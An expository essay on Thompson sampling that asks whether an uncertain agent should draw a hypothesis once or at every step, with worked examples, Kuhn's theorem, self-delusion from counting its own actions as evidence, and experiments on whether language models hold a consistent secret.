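# Whether an uncertain agent should sample its model of the world once or at every step

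## What it means to act on a sampled hypothesis

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a family of methods for choosing actions when an agent does not know how its world works. The agent keeps a list of candidate descriptions of the world, with a probability for each. It picks one at random according to those probabilities and acts as if it were true. The method is in wide commercial use. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that have used it, for tasks such as choosing advertisements.

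The basic recipe doesn't specify how long the agent should act on the description it has picked. The agent can pick once and keep that description, pick again before every action, or do something in between. The choice affects how fast the agent learns, whether its actions are consistent with one another, and how bad the outcome can be when the description is wrong.

### The terms, with one example

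A courier crosses a river every morning, by a bridge or a tunnel, and wants as many clear crossings as possible.

A *hypothesis* is one possible complete description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. The courier has two hypotheses about the bridge, which is clear on 80 mornings in 100 if it is good and on 20 if it is bad. The tunnel is clear on 50 mornings in 100 under both hypotheses.

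The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, here 0.5 for each hypothesis. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that designers can use the prior to include what they already know. For example, a courier who had heard of roadworks on the bridge would start with a probability below 0.5 for "good bridge".

The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis given what the agent has observed so far. *Bayes' rule* computes it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then dividing each product by their sum. After a slow first morning on the bridge, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "good bridge" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "bad bridge", so the posterior probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. A first morning in the tunnel would have left both at 0.5, because the two hypotheses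 make the same predictions about the tunnel.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation, such as "take the bridge until it is slow twice in a row, then switch to the tunnel". Each hypothesis has its own best policy. The agent should always take the bridge if the bridge is good and always take the tunnel if the bridge is bad.

A *draw* is one hypothesis picked at random, with probability equal to its posterior, and then treated as true. If the courier's posterior for "good bridge" is 0.2, she draws it one time in five and then takes the bridge. Her draw is a description of the world, not a forecast of this morning's traffic. Russo and colleagues point out that people commonly confuse the two.

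*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. If the bridge is good, a courier who spends 100 mornings in the tunnel expects 50 clear crossings, while one who knew this would expect 80, so her regret is 30.

The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected total reward under the agent's probabilities, counting the value of what it will learn. That value can change which choice is best. After the slow first morning, the bridge has a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 chance of being clear tomorrow, and the tunnel has 0.5. With one delivery left, the courier should take the tunnel. With 100 left, staying in the tunnel yields 50 clear crossings on average. Suppose she instead tries the bridge twice more, keeps to it if it is clear both times, and otherwise returns to the tunnel. The two trials yield 0.64 clear crossings on average.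 The bridge is clear both times with probability 0.16, and that result would raise the probability of "good bridge" to 0.8 and the bridge's chance of being clear to 0.68. Her expected total is 0.64 + 98 × (0.16 × 0.68 + 0.84 × 0.5), or about 52.5. Another plan may do better still, but this one shows that never leaving the tunnel is not Bayes-optimal.

To find the best plan, an agent has to weigh every course of action against every sequence of observations that might follow. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) describes this computation as generally intractable even for simple toy problems. Sampling a hypothesis avoids most of this work, because the agent only has to plan for one hypothesis at a time, as though that hypothesis were certain.

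### From one draw to a draw at every step

The *holding period* is the number of steps for which an agent acts on one sampled hypothesis. A *draw-once agent* draws a hypothesis at deployment and keeps it, so its holding period is its whole working life. An *every-step agent* makes an independent draw from the current posterior before each action, so its holding period is one. Other agents fall between these two, redrawing every ten steps, at the start of each task, or when the evidence against the current hypothesis is strong enough. An every-step agent may act on one hypothesis now and a rival hypothesis at the next step, even if the posterior has not changed.

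The every-step schedule is the older one. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) was concerned with research planning, where an experimenter may have to act on meagre data before more can be collected. Thompson (1935) restated his rule in *On the Theory of Apportionment*. The rule gives the first of two treatments to a share P of the cases, where P is the probability that it is the better one. He wanted to avoid treating the two alike up to some point and then dropping one entirely.

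To avoid the calculation, Thompson built a randomising device from the lid of a cardboard box and ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. The numbers of bright and dull balls depended on how many times he had tried each treatment. He shuffled the balls, let them line up, and used their order to choose the next treatment, with a criterion based on each treatment's failures. Then he ran the trial on simulated patients, added a ball and shuffled again. In one set-up, the first treatment always failed and the second failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, Thompson used the worse treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

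When an agent chooses between treatments, each action is a complete experiment, because the patient recovers or does not before the agent samples again. How long the agent keeps a sampled hypothesis matters only when a reward depends on several actions in a row, as in finding the way out of a maze.

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to problems of that kind, using Markov decision processes, in which the world is always in one of a set of states and the chance of moving to another depends only on the current state and the action. His agent drew a hypothesis at the start of each trial and kept it to the end. If the task had no natural trials, the agent redrew every N steps, where N depended on how many moves ahead it was likely to need to plan. In his maze experiment, the agent redrew whenever it returned to the start, and also every 24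 steps because it might never get back there. Earlier work by Dearden, Friedman and Andre had resampled as often as possible. Strens argued that keeping the hypothesis makes exploration consistent over a stretch of time, which can help the agent learn. His agent did redraw before every action in his introductory example, a choice between two actions with unknown payoffs, as Thompson did.

Ortega and Braun went back to redrawing at every step, and did so for environments in general, including those where the next observation may depend on the entire history. They assume that the designer already has a good controller for each hypothesis. Their "Bayesian control rule" gives each action the probability

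P(action) = Σ P(hypothesis | history) × P(action | hypothesis, history),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and the last factor is the probability that the controller built for that hypothesis would take the action. In practice the agent draws a hypothesis from the posterior, lets its controller choose one action, observes the result and draws again. (The posterior here treats the agent's own past actions in a special way, which is a subject of its own.) Ortega and Braun are candid that their rule is not Bayes-optimal, and they suggest keeping one hypothesis for several steps as a possible remedy where constant switching does harm.

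### A hundred steps without feedback

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.7 to hypothesis A and 0.3 to hypothesis B, and acts for 100 steps. At each step, it acts on one hypothesis and scores a point if that hypothesis is true. It observes nothing, not even its score, so its posterior never changes.

The draw-once agent picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its pick is right if it draws A and A is true, or draws B and B is true:

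0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

It then scores 100 with probability 0.58 and 0 with probability 0.42, which averages 58.

The every-step agent acts on A on about 70 steps and on B on about 30, whichever is true. It scores about 70 if A is true and about 30 if B is true. Its average is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, the same as before.

An agent that skips the draw and always acts on A scores 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. It averages 70.

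The table adds an agent that redraws every ten steps. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average.

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws once | 58 | 49.4 | 42% |
| Redraws every 10 steps | 58 | 23.4 | 0.8% |
| Redraws at every step | 58 | 18.9 | practically nil |
| Always acts on A | 70 | 45.8 | 30% |

The holding period doesn't affect the average score, because each step has a 0.58 chance of earning a point however the draws are grouped. It does affect the spread. For a holding period of h steps that divides 100 evenly, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 336 + 21h. The 336 comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, and redrawing doesn't reduce it. The 21h comes from the luck of the draws, which averages out when there are many of them. Whether a small spread is good depends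 on what the points are for. If a score near zero means ruin, the every-step agent is far safer. If anything under 90 points counts as failure, the draw-once agent succeeds 58% of the time and the every-step agent essentially never does.

Both sampling agents lose 12 points and gain nothing in return. An agent that acts on A with probability q and on B otherwise has an expected score per step of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. If the likelier hypothesis has probability p, sampling loses an expected (1 − p)(2p − 1) per step. This loss is zero at p = 0.5, where both choices are equally good, and at p = 1, where the agent always draws the same hypothesis. It peaks at 0.125 when p = 0.75, so the 0.7 case is close to the worst.

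Thompson originally proposed this rule to equalize two risks: using the first treatment when the second is better, and using the second when the first is better. Using each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is better makes these risks equal. At P = 0.7, each is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and their total of 0.42 is the 42 points in 100 that the sampling agents lose. Always using the likelier treatment would lower the total to 0.30, all of it from the cases where the other treatment is better.

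Ortega and Braun minimise relative entropy, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities for its actions lie from those of the controller built for the true environment. The measure becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to an action the right controller would take. In the example it is smallest at q = 0.7, but the expected score is highest at q = 1. A companion paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010), classes the rule as a form of "probability matching", which means choosing each option with the probability that it is right. For an agent that wants points and will never learn anything, probability matching is a mistake. The justification for accepting a lower expected score has to come from somewhere else, and learning is the obvious candidate.

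### What changes when the agent can learn

Feedback alone does not make sampling better than acting on the likelier hypothesis. If the agent in the example sees after each step whether it scored, it knows after one step which hypothesis is true. The agent that starts with the likelier hypothesis then averages 0.7 + 99 = 99.7 points, and the every-step agent averages 0.58 + 99 = 99.58. The draw-once agent, which keeps its draw whatever happens, still averages 58. Redrawing from an updated posterior reduces the average loss due to sampling from 12 points to 0.12. Some loss remains because the agent learns just as much from acting on A as from acting on B.

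After the courier's slow first morning, however, the likelier hypothesis is "bad bridge", whose best policy is the tunnel, and she learns nothing about the bridge by taking the tunnel. If she always acts on the likelier hypothesis, she will never cross the bridge again. If the bridge is actually good, she loses 30 clear crossings in every 100 for as long as she works. A courier who samples at every step takes the bridge with probability 0.2 the next morning and updates on what she finds. She soon takes it only rarely if it is bad, but switches to it as the evidence builds up if it is good.

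Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three actions that either succeed or fail. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the best current estimate, would stay with the first more or less for ever. A sampling agent picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third. It therefore experiments with the third action, whose success rate is still uncertain, and almost never tries the second.

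They also simulated three actions with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each method ten thousand times for a thousand periods. The greedy agent sometimes got stuck. If the worst action succeeded on its first two tries, its estimated success rate stayed above the 0.5 initially estimated for the other actions, so the agent never tried them. The greedy agent's average regret per period did not go to zero, while the sampling agent's did.

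That is good evidence for sampling over a greedy rule, though not over every rule that explores without sampling. It also leaves open how long an agent should keep a sampled hypothesis, because each action in these simulations is a complete experiment, as it was with Thompson's patients. An agent that redraws at every step therefore never abandons a test halfway through.

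## Deciding whether the agent's own past actions count as evidence

In the example of a hundred steps without feedback, the draw-once agent scored 100 or 0, and the every-step agent scored about 70 or about 30. Both drew from the same probabilities, but their scores spread differently because the every-step agent ignored its own past actions. After acting on A at one step, it was no more likely to act on A at the next. If an agent lets its past actions change the probabilities it draws from, it can redraw before every action and still behave exactly like an agent that drew once.

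### How repeated draws can reproduce a single draw

Suppose each hypothesis h comes with a policy that gives a probability for every action after every history. The draw-once agent picks h with probability prior(h) and follows h's policy from then on. An onlooker who cannot see the draw can still infer something about it from what the agent does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent drew h is

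v(h) = prior(h) × P(past actions | h's policy) ÷ Σ [prior(g) × P(past actions | g's policy)],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses g. To get P(past actions | h's policy), the onlooker multiplies together the probabilities that h's policy gave, step by step, to the actions the agent took.

v(h) does not include the likelihood of the observations. The agent drew its hypothesis at random, without knowing which one was true, so the world's response to a given action does not depend on the draw. An observation may change what h's policy does next, but it is not evidence of which hypothesis the agent drew.

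The onlooker therefore gives the next action the probability

P(action) = Σ v(h) × P(action | h's policy, history).

A second agent samples a hypothesis h with probability v(h) before every action and follows h's policy for that action only. Its probability of taking a given next action is the same sum.

The two agents also agree over whole sequences. Let W(t) be the sum, over all hypotheses h, of prior(h) times the probability that h's policy would have taken the first t actions. The second agent takes the t-th action with probability W(t) ÷ W(t − 1). Multiplying these fractions over all steps leaves only the final W, which is the probability that the draw-once agent takes the same sequence of actions. So in any world, both agents have the same probability of producing any given history.

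For example, suppose hypotheses A and B start at 0.5 each, and A's policy goes left with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.1. After the agent goes left once, v(A) = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so an agent that redraws from v goes left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that draws only once goes left on the first step with probability 0.5 and on both steps with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Its probability of going left again after going left once is therefore 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82, the same as for the agent that redraws.

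In the hundred-step example, the two policies never take the same action. The first action therefore puts all of v's weight on the hypothesis drawn first, and every later draw returns that hypothesis. An agent that redraws from v at each of the hundred steps scores 100 with probability 0.58 and 0 with probability 0.42, just as if it had drawn once. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing both how often it draws and what it draws from.

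### Kuhn's theorem and the need for memory

Harold Kuhn proved the general result in 1953. Game theorists call a random choice among complete plans a *mixed strategy*, and a rule that randomises separately at each decision point a *behaviour strategy*. Kuhn's theorem applies to finite games in which the player has *perfect recall*, meaning that it remembers every action it took and everything it knew at the time. In such a game, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities of all outcomes, and vice versa.

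The derivation above converts a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy. It requires memory, because an agent that has lost the record of its actions cannot compute v(h). To convert a behaviour strategy into a mixed one, the agent can make all its random choices in advance. The every-step agent in the hundred-step example could write out a list of a hundred letters at deployment, each of them A with probability 0.7, and work down the list. It would then be following a single draw for its whole life, but that draw would be a plan that switches between hypotheses, which neither A nor B recommends. Kuhn's theorem equates ways of randomising over plans, and it does not guarantee that a single draw of a *hypothesis* can match every rule that randomises step by step.

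Without perfect recall, a single draw can produce patterns of action that repeated draws cannot. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice and has forgotten its first turn by the time it makes the second. If it tosses a coin at the start to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", its two turns always match, and each direction comes up half the time. If it tosses a coin at each turn, they match only half the time. An every-step agent that records its actions but doesn't use them to update its weights is in the same position as one that forgot them.

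Repeated draws can also produce outcomes that a single draw cannot. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) described an absent-minded driver whose road home has two exits. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. The exits look alike, and when the driver reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Any fixed plan must therefore prescribe the same action at both exits, so he has only two. "Always leave" yields 0 and "always drive on" yields 1, so one draw between them yields at most 1 on average.

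If he randomises afresh at each exit and drives on with probability p, he expects

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising at each exit gives him some chance of driving on at the first and leaving at the second, the one combination that pays 4. Redrawing helps him only because his memory is poor, since a driver who could count exits would take the second and earn 4.

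### Three ways to weight the next draw

An agent with a full record can choose which parts should affect its next draw. Suppose the agent that has just turned left then makes an observation that had probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. It can update its even prior on its own action, on the observation, or on both.

| What the agent updates on | Weight on A | Chance that it goes left next |
|---|---|---|
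| Its own action only | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The observation only | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.65 |

If the agent updates on its own action, it assigns each h the weight v(h), the probability that it would be holding h if it had drawn only once. An agent that redraws from these weights is as consistent as one that draws once, and it learns just as little. Although the observation favours B by four to one, the agent still goes left 82% of the time.

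Updating on the observation gives the posterior probability that h is true. The every-step agent samples from this posterior, as does Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule.

The weights that use both kinds of evidence are neither the probability that the agent would be holding h nor the probability that h is true. Under these weights, the agent's own left turn counts nine to one in favour of A and outweighs the observation's four to one against. If the agent goes left five times and makes the same kind of unfavourable observation each time, the combined odds on A rise to (9/4)⁵, or about 58 to 1. The posterior odds on A after those five observations are 1 to 1,024.

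### Why an agent's own choice is not news about the world

Updating on both actions and observations is correct for someone watching an expert who already knows which hypothesis is true. The expert's left turn is good evidence for A, because the truth of A helped to cause it. It is a mistake for an agent to apply the same calculation to its own actions. If it turned left because of a random draw, it knew nothing about the world that would make the turn informative.

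Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake self-delusion and illustrate it with a choice between two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. A designer builds a probability model from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent then uses the model to act, without being told where the prize is. The model reasonably gives each box a probability of one half, and the agent picks one at random. Because the expert's choice always matched the prize's location, an agent that treats its own choice as more data becomes certain that the box it picked contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

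The repair is to delete one factor from Bayes' rule. With a for the agent's action and o for the observation that followed, the spectator's rule and the agent's rule are:

P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, a)

Researchers on causation write do(a) for an action that someone imposes from outside, rather than one that arises from its usual causes. The second line omits the factor P(a | h) because h did not help cause the action, so the agent can't learn from having chosen it. The action still matters in the last factor because what the agent should expect to see depends on what it did, and the agent can therefore learn from the action's effects.

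In a slightly larger experiment, Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert facing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the good machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The researchers had the model play twenty rounds without being told which machine was good, and showed three runs for each way of updating. When the agent updated on its own actions as well as the payouts, it settled on the good machine in one run. In another, it played machine 3, a poor one, in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In the third, it spent 14 rounds on machine 2, also a poor one. When it updated on the payouts alone, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the good one by the end of all three runs.

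Six runs only illustrate the problem, but the probabilities explain why the agent got stuck. Each time it plays machine 3, it counts that action as evidence, which multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the good one, relative to any other machine, by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. A round without a payout divides those odds by only 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The odds in favor of a machine therefore double each time the agent plays it and loses.

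The usual reinforcement learning methods avoid the problem of treating the agent's own actions as evidence, because their models of the world take actions as inputs and don't predict them. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations in a single stream. Even then, Ortega and colleagues expect little harm if the observations quickly reveal the true hypothesis.

They also propose a training method to remove the error. The agent predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own, after which the expert reveals what it would have done. The agent is scored on how well it predicted the expert, so it never learns to treat its own choice as the expert's. The expert must be available to respond to situations the agent has created. Recordings are generally not enough, because once the agent departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer shows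 how the expert would respond to the agent's situation. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings as an open problem.

Their rule does not apply when a supervisor who knows the site picks one of the agent's actions. That choice carries information, so the agent should record the supervisor's instruction as an observation.

### What this means for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the program around it picks one and adds it to the text. In a conversation, that text includes both the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, so the next prediction depends on both, as in the bottom row of the table.

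Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined exchange. A customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when asked again, it answers cheeseburgers. They attribute this to the model treating its own statements as facts it was given, even though those statements are not evidence of what the kitchen serves.

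The choice between sampling once and sampling at every step matters when an assistant is supposed to have made up a secret. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a game of twenty questions in which a language model is asked to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. A human player picks an object and keeps it. The model, they argue, does not settle on one, but produces each answer to fit the earlier answers while a whole set of objects remains possible. They suggest testing this by regenerating the model's last reply after the user gives up and the model names its object. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which a player who had picked an object at the start could not do. The paper supports this by argument and gives no measured rates.

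*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to a variant that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the answer takes shape from the questions.

The derivation of v(h) shows that this difference need not matter much to someone who plays only once. Suppose there are ten equally likely objects, four of which are animals. A player who picks an object in advance answers "yes" to "Is it an animal?" in 40% of games. A player with no object in mind can say "yes" with probability 0.4, strike out the objects that no longer fit, and treat the next question the same way. When the guesser gives up, this player names one of the remaining objects at random. The two players produce every possible game equally often, because the second is redrawing from v(h), which is each object's prior probability multiplied by 1 if the object fits the past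 answers and by 0 if it does not.

Regenerating a reply distinguishes a player with a real secret from one who redraws, because it creates two continuations of the same history. A real secret is the same in both, but a player who redraws chooses again in each, so if k equally likely objects remain, the two choices match only one time in k.

### Tests within a single conversation

Experiments can test whether actual models manage even the weaker kind of consistency. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In each trial they asked whether it was one particular number, and they ran 200 trials per number. For any player who picks a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. Seven of the models denied every number in every trial, so their total was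 0. The total was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A total near 1 does not show that a model holds a number, because a player who decides only when asked, saying "yes" to each number in proportion to its probability, also reaches a total of 1. Huang and colleagues take a total far from 1 as a sign that the model holds no number, but it is also a sign that the model is not deciding in this way. A model that denies all ten numbers, for example, behaves like neither kind of player. GPT-4o's total also varied with the size of the range, from 2.18 with three numbers to 0.92 with seven and 0.08 with twenty.

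In a second test, Huang and colleagues had the model pick one of 60 everyday objects and asked it up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. The model failed a game when no object on the list fitted all its answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of 200 games, and GPT-4o-mini completed none. This is a fair test of whether a model acts *as if* it had a secret, because the test never rewinds the conversation.

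The result is weaker evidence about the cause. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to GPT-4o's lack of a secret object, but it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games in a version where they told it its object at every question and gave it the correct rankings of all the objects. Most of the failures in the original version may therefore come from mistakes in comparing objects.

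Their last test fits the idea of a late draw well. The model had to think of four numbers, move and remove them in a series of steps without stating them, and at the end name both the last number left and one it had set aside. The two are always equal if the player has tracked real numbers. Most models that answered directly succeeded in under 10% of 150 trials. Among models that write out hidden reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 and o3-mini in 145. The assistant's earlier turns in this routine are stock acknowledgements, so a reasoning model can choose four numbers at the end, work through all the steps at once, and answer correctly without having held any numbers along the way.

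### Tests that branch the conversation

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used branches of a conversation to test whether a model changes its secret during a guessing game. The model chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answered another model's questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy which item the model had selected, and then continued the original. In the number game, the reported item changed on 17% of turns for Seed-1.6, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With named things, the rates were 11%, 23% and 12%. Nearly every game contained at least one change. The researchers ran these models at temperature 0, which makes the program always choose the most probable token, so random token choice does not explain the changes.

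In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to describing the result as a drift in the model's internal belief, because a belief can only drift if it already existed. The question about the selected item is itself new text, and the model computes its answer after reading it. The answer therefore shows what the model favours at that moment, but not what, if anything, it had settled on earlier.

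Shkolnikov supports this with a thought experiment in which the game is run many times with the same questions. The temperature is 0 until the user asks for the secret, and only the final answer is random. The final answers may differ, but the text and the model's internal state were identical in every run until then, so the model can't have chosen a different secret in each run. His objection doesn't change Luo and colleagues' practical finding that a user who asks at different points will get different answers. But he attributes this to the model never having fixed a secret, whereas they attribute it to the model losing one.

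Shkolnikov allows that a model may represent a choice internally before stating it, and he considers measurements of its internal activity better evidence than its later reports. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) provides such measurements for a different task, in which a model answers a question from two documents that support different answers. A simple classifier could tell which document a Qwen model was using from its internal activity around the answer, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were much weaker for activity at the end of the prompt or the start of the response. For that task, the choice seems to form about when the model states it. The experiment covers only single answers, so it does not test whether a choice lasts from one turn to the next.

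Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested most directly whether a model had a fixed secret, and also tried to give it one. In their two games, the model either picks a word for the user to guess letter by letter or plays a patient with an undisclosed illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed secret, and all of them fitted everything said so far. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the other four.

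A player with a real secret always passes. With five equally likely candidates, a player who redraws in each branch passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. The table gives the percentage of 50 games each model passed, first for the word game and then for the diagnosis game.

| Model | Conversation only | All hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 / 2 | 94 / 66 | 76 / 70 |
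| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 / 26 | 82 / 54 | 98 / 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 / 12 | 94 / 16 | 92 / 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 / 14 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 56 |

Given only the conversation, most of the models did about as well as a player who redraws, and some did worse. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied all five candidates, including the secret it had named in the other branch.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that an agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot guarantee answers that match its secret while the conversation leaves that secret undetermined. If two secrets fit the conversation so far and the next question calls for "yes" under one and "no" under the other, the agent has the same probability of saying "yes" in both cases, so it cannot be certain of answering correctly in both. This does not contradict Kuhn's theorem, which requires perfect recall, because the proof assumes that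 the agent chose its secret at the start and then lost access to it. The theorem still allows such an agent to play a single game so that some secret always fits its answers.

Models that reason before they answer could pick a secret in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat services discard that reasoning after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues found that keeping the reasoning mostly solved the problem but made the text grow rapidly. Having the program maintain a short private note, which the model rewrote every turn, worked nearly as well and often better, usually in under 100 tokens. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, mostly failed because the secret had never been in the conversation. Private notes did not solve the problem for Qwen3 32B in the diagnosis game, where the model often revealed its secret illness.

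The same applies to a language model told to pick a hypothesis at random and act on it. Unless the text the model receives at the next turn includes the draw, the instruction does not create a draw-once agent, even if the model says it has chosen. A hypothesis seldom needs to be secret, so the program can write the draw into the agent's working log and leave it there for as long as the designer wants the agent to hold it.

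## Choosing how long to hold a draw while learning

A program can keep a draw in an agent's log for one step or for a year. In the hundred-step example without feedback, the holding period changed the spread of the scores but not their average. If the agent learns, the holding period also changes the average, because it can learn some facts only by following one plan for many steps.

### A reward at one end of a chain

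Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of positions. The agent starts in the middle, N steps from either end. The only reward is at one of the ends, and the agent considers both equally likely to hold it. It already knows what its moves do. Suppose it returns to the middle after every N steps. Each of these N-step stretches is an *episode*.

If an agent holds its draw for the whole episode and draws "right", it walks N steps to the right and finds either the reward or an empty end. Either way, it then knows where the reward is. It misses the reward half the time in the first episode and never afterwards, so its regret averages half a reward.

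An every-step agent draws again before each move. It learns nothing from the positions along the way, so its posterior stays at one half and it moves at random. With N = 10, it reaches the rewarding end in ten steps only if all ten draws place the reward there, which has probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. It would learn just as much from reaching the empty end, so its chance of finding out where the reward is in any one episode is 1/512, and it needs 512 episodes on average. Russo and colleagues give 2ᴺ episodes, here 1,024, as the minimum wait for the first reward. The figure here is half that because it also counts what the agent learns at the empty end. Adding one to N doubles the wait, which reaches 524,288 episodes at N = 20.

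An agent can also hold each draw for part of an episode. It then reaches an end only if all its draws in that episode agree. For N = 10:

| Holding period | Chance of reaching an end in one episode | Average number of episodes until it knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/512 | 512 |
| 2 steps | 1/16 | 16 |
| 5 steps | 1/2 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 1 |

The draw-once agent, by contrast, fails because it never redraws. Its posterior becomes certain when it reaches an end in the first episode, but it keeps acting on the draw it made at deployment. If it drew the wrong end, it walks there in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes with N = 10, the draw-once agent loses 500 rewards on average, the every-step agent loses about 439, and an agent that redraws at the start of each episode loses half a reward.

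Russo and colleagues simulated the every-step and per-episode agents on chains of different lengths, with two priors. Under the first, which is the prior described above, the every-step agent did as badly as the arithmetic predicts. Under the second, the agents did not know what their moves did or where rewards might be, so they started with a uniform prior over where each action leads and a normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, over the reward of each action in each position. The every-step agent did less badly under this second prior, but it still did worse than the per-episode agent, and the gap grew with the length of the chain.

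The gap was smaller under the second prior because an agent could learn from single steps. Under the first prior, an agent learns nothing by looking at a position in the middle, since it already knows that the position is empty. Under the second, any unvisited position might hold a reward, and an agent that finds none there has a reason to try somewhere else next. The loss from sampling at every step therefore depends on both how far the agent has to go and how much it can learn along the way.

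Redrawing less often also saves computation. The agent has to work out the best policy for each hypothesis it draws, so on a ten-step chain, an agent that redraws at every step plans ten times per episode, while one that draws once per episode plans once.

### The same comparison with neural networks

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that an agent directs over several steps. Suppose an agent can take three steps along a chain, with a small known reward three steps to the left and an unknown reward three steps to the right. With ordinary planning, an agent that looks ahead for rewards but explores only one step at a time can reach the left end. It has no reason to head right, because the first step that way gives it no reward and no information. An agent will go to the right end only if it can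 also plan several steps ahead to learn what is there.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" compares holding periods using a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. The paper's version, bootstrapped DQN, has several output branches called heads. The heads start from different random values and can learn from different random selections of the agent's experience, so they disagree most about what the agent has seen least. Their disagreement stands in for a posterior. At the start of each episode, the program picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends. A head is a draw only in a looser sense, because it estimates the value of actions and doesn't fully describe the world, but the program still has to decide how long to keep it.

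The test used chains of N positions, with N greater than 3. The agent started at the second position from the left, and each episode lasted N + 9 steps. It could settle for a small, familiar reward or look for a larger one that it had yet to discover at the far right. Always heading right earned 10 per episode, the highest possible total. Osband and colleagues counted a chain as learned once the agent had earned that total in 100 episodes. They gave each method 2,000 episodes, ran it three times for each length of chain, and reported the median learning time.

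Two of the comparison methods used the same network. One picked a new head at every step, and the other, ensemble voting, took the action that most heads rated highest. Only the version that kept one head for the whole episode succeeded on long chains.

The researchers also plotted a lower limit on the expected learning time of any agent that explores one step at a time, which is 99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ episodes. The power of two is the expected wait for the first perfect episode, and the 99 is the number of further perfect episodes needed to reach 100. The limit is 611 episodes for N = 20, 2,147 for N = 22 and 524,387 for N = 30. From N = 22, such an agent would on average need more than the 2,000 episodes available.

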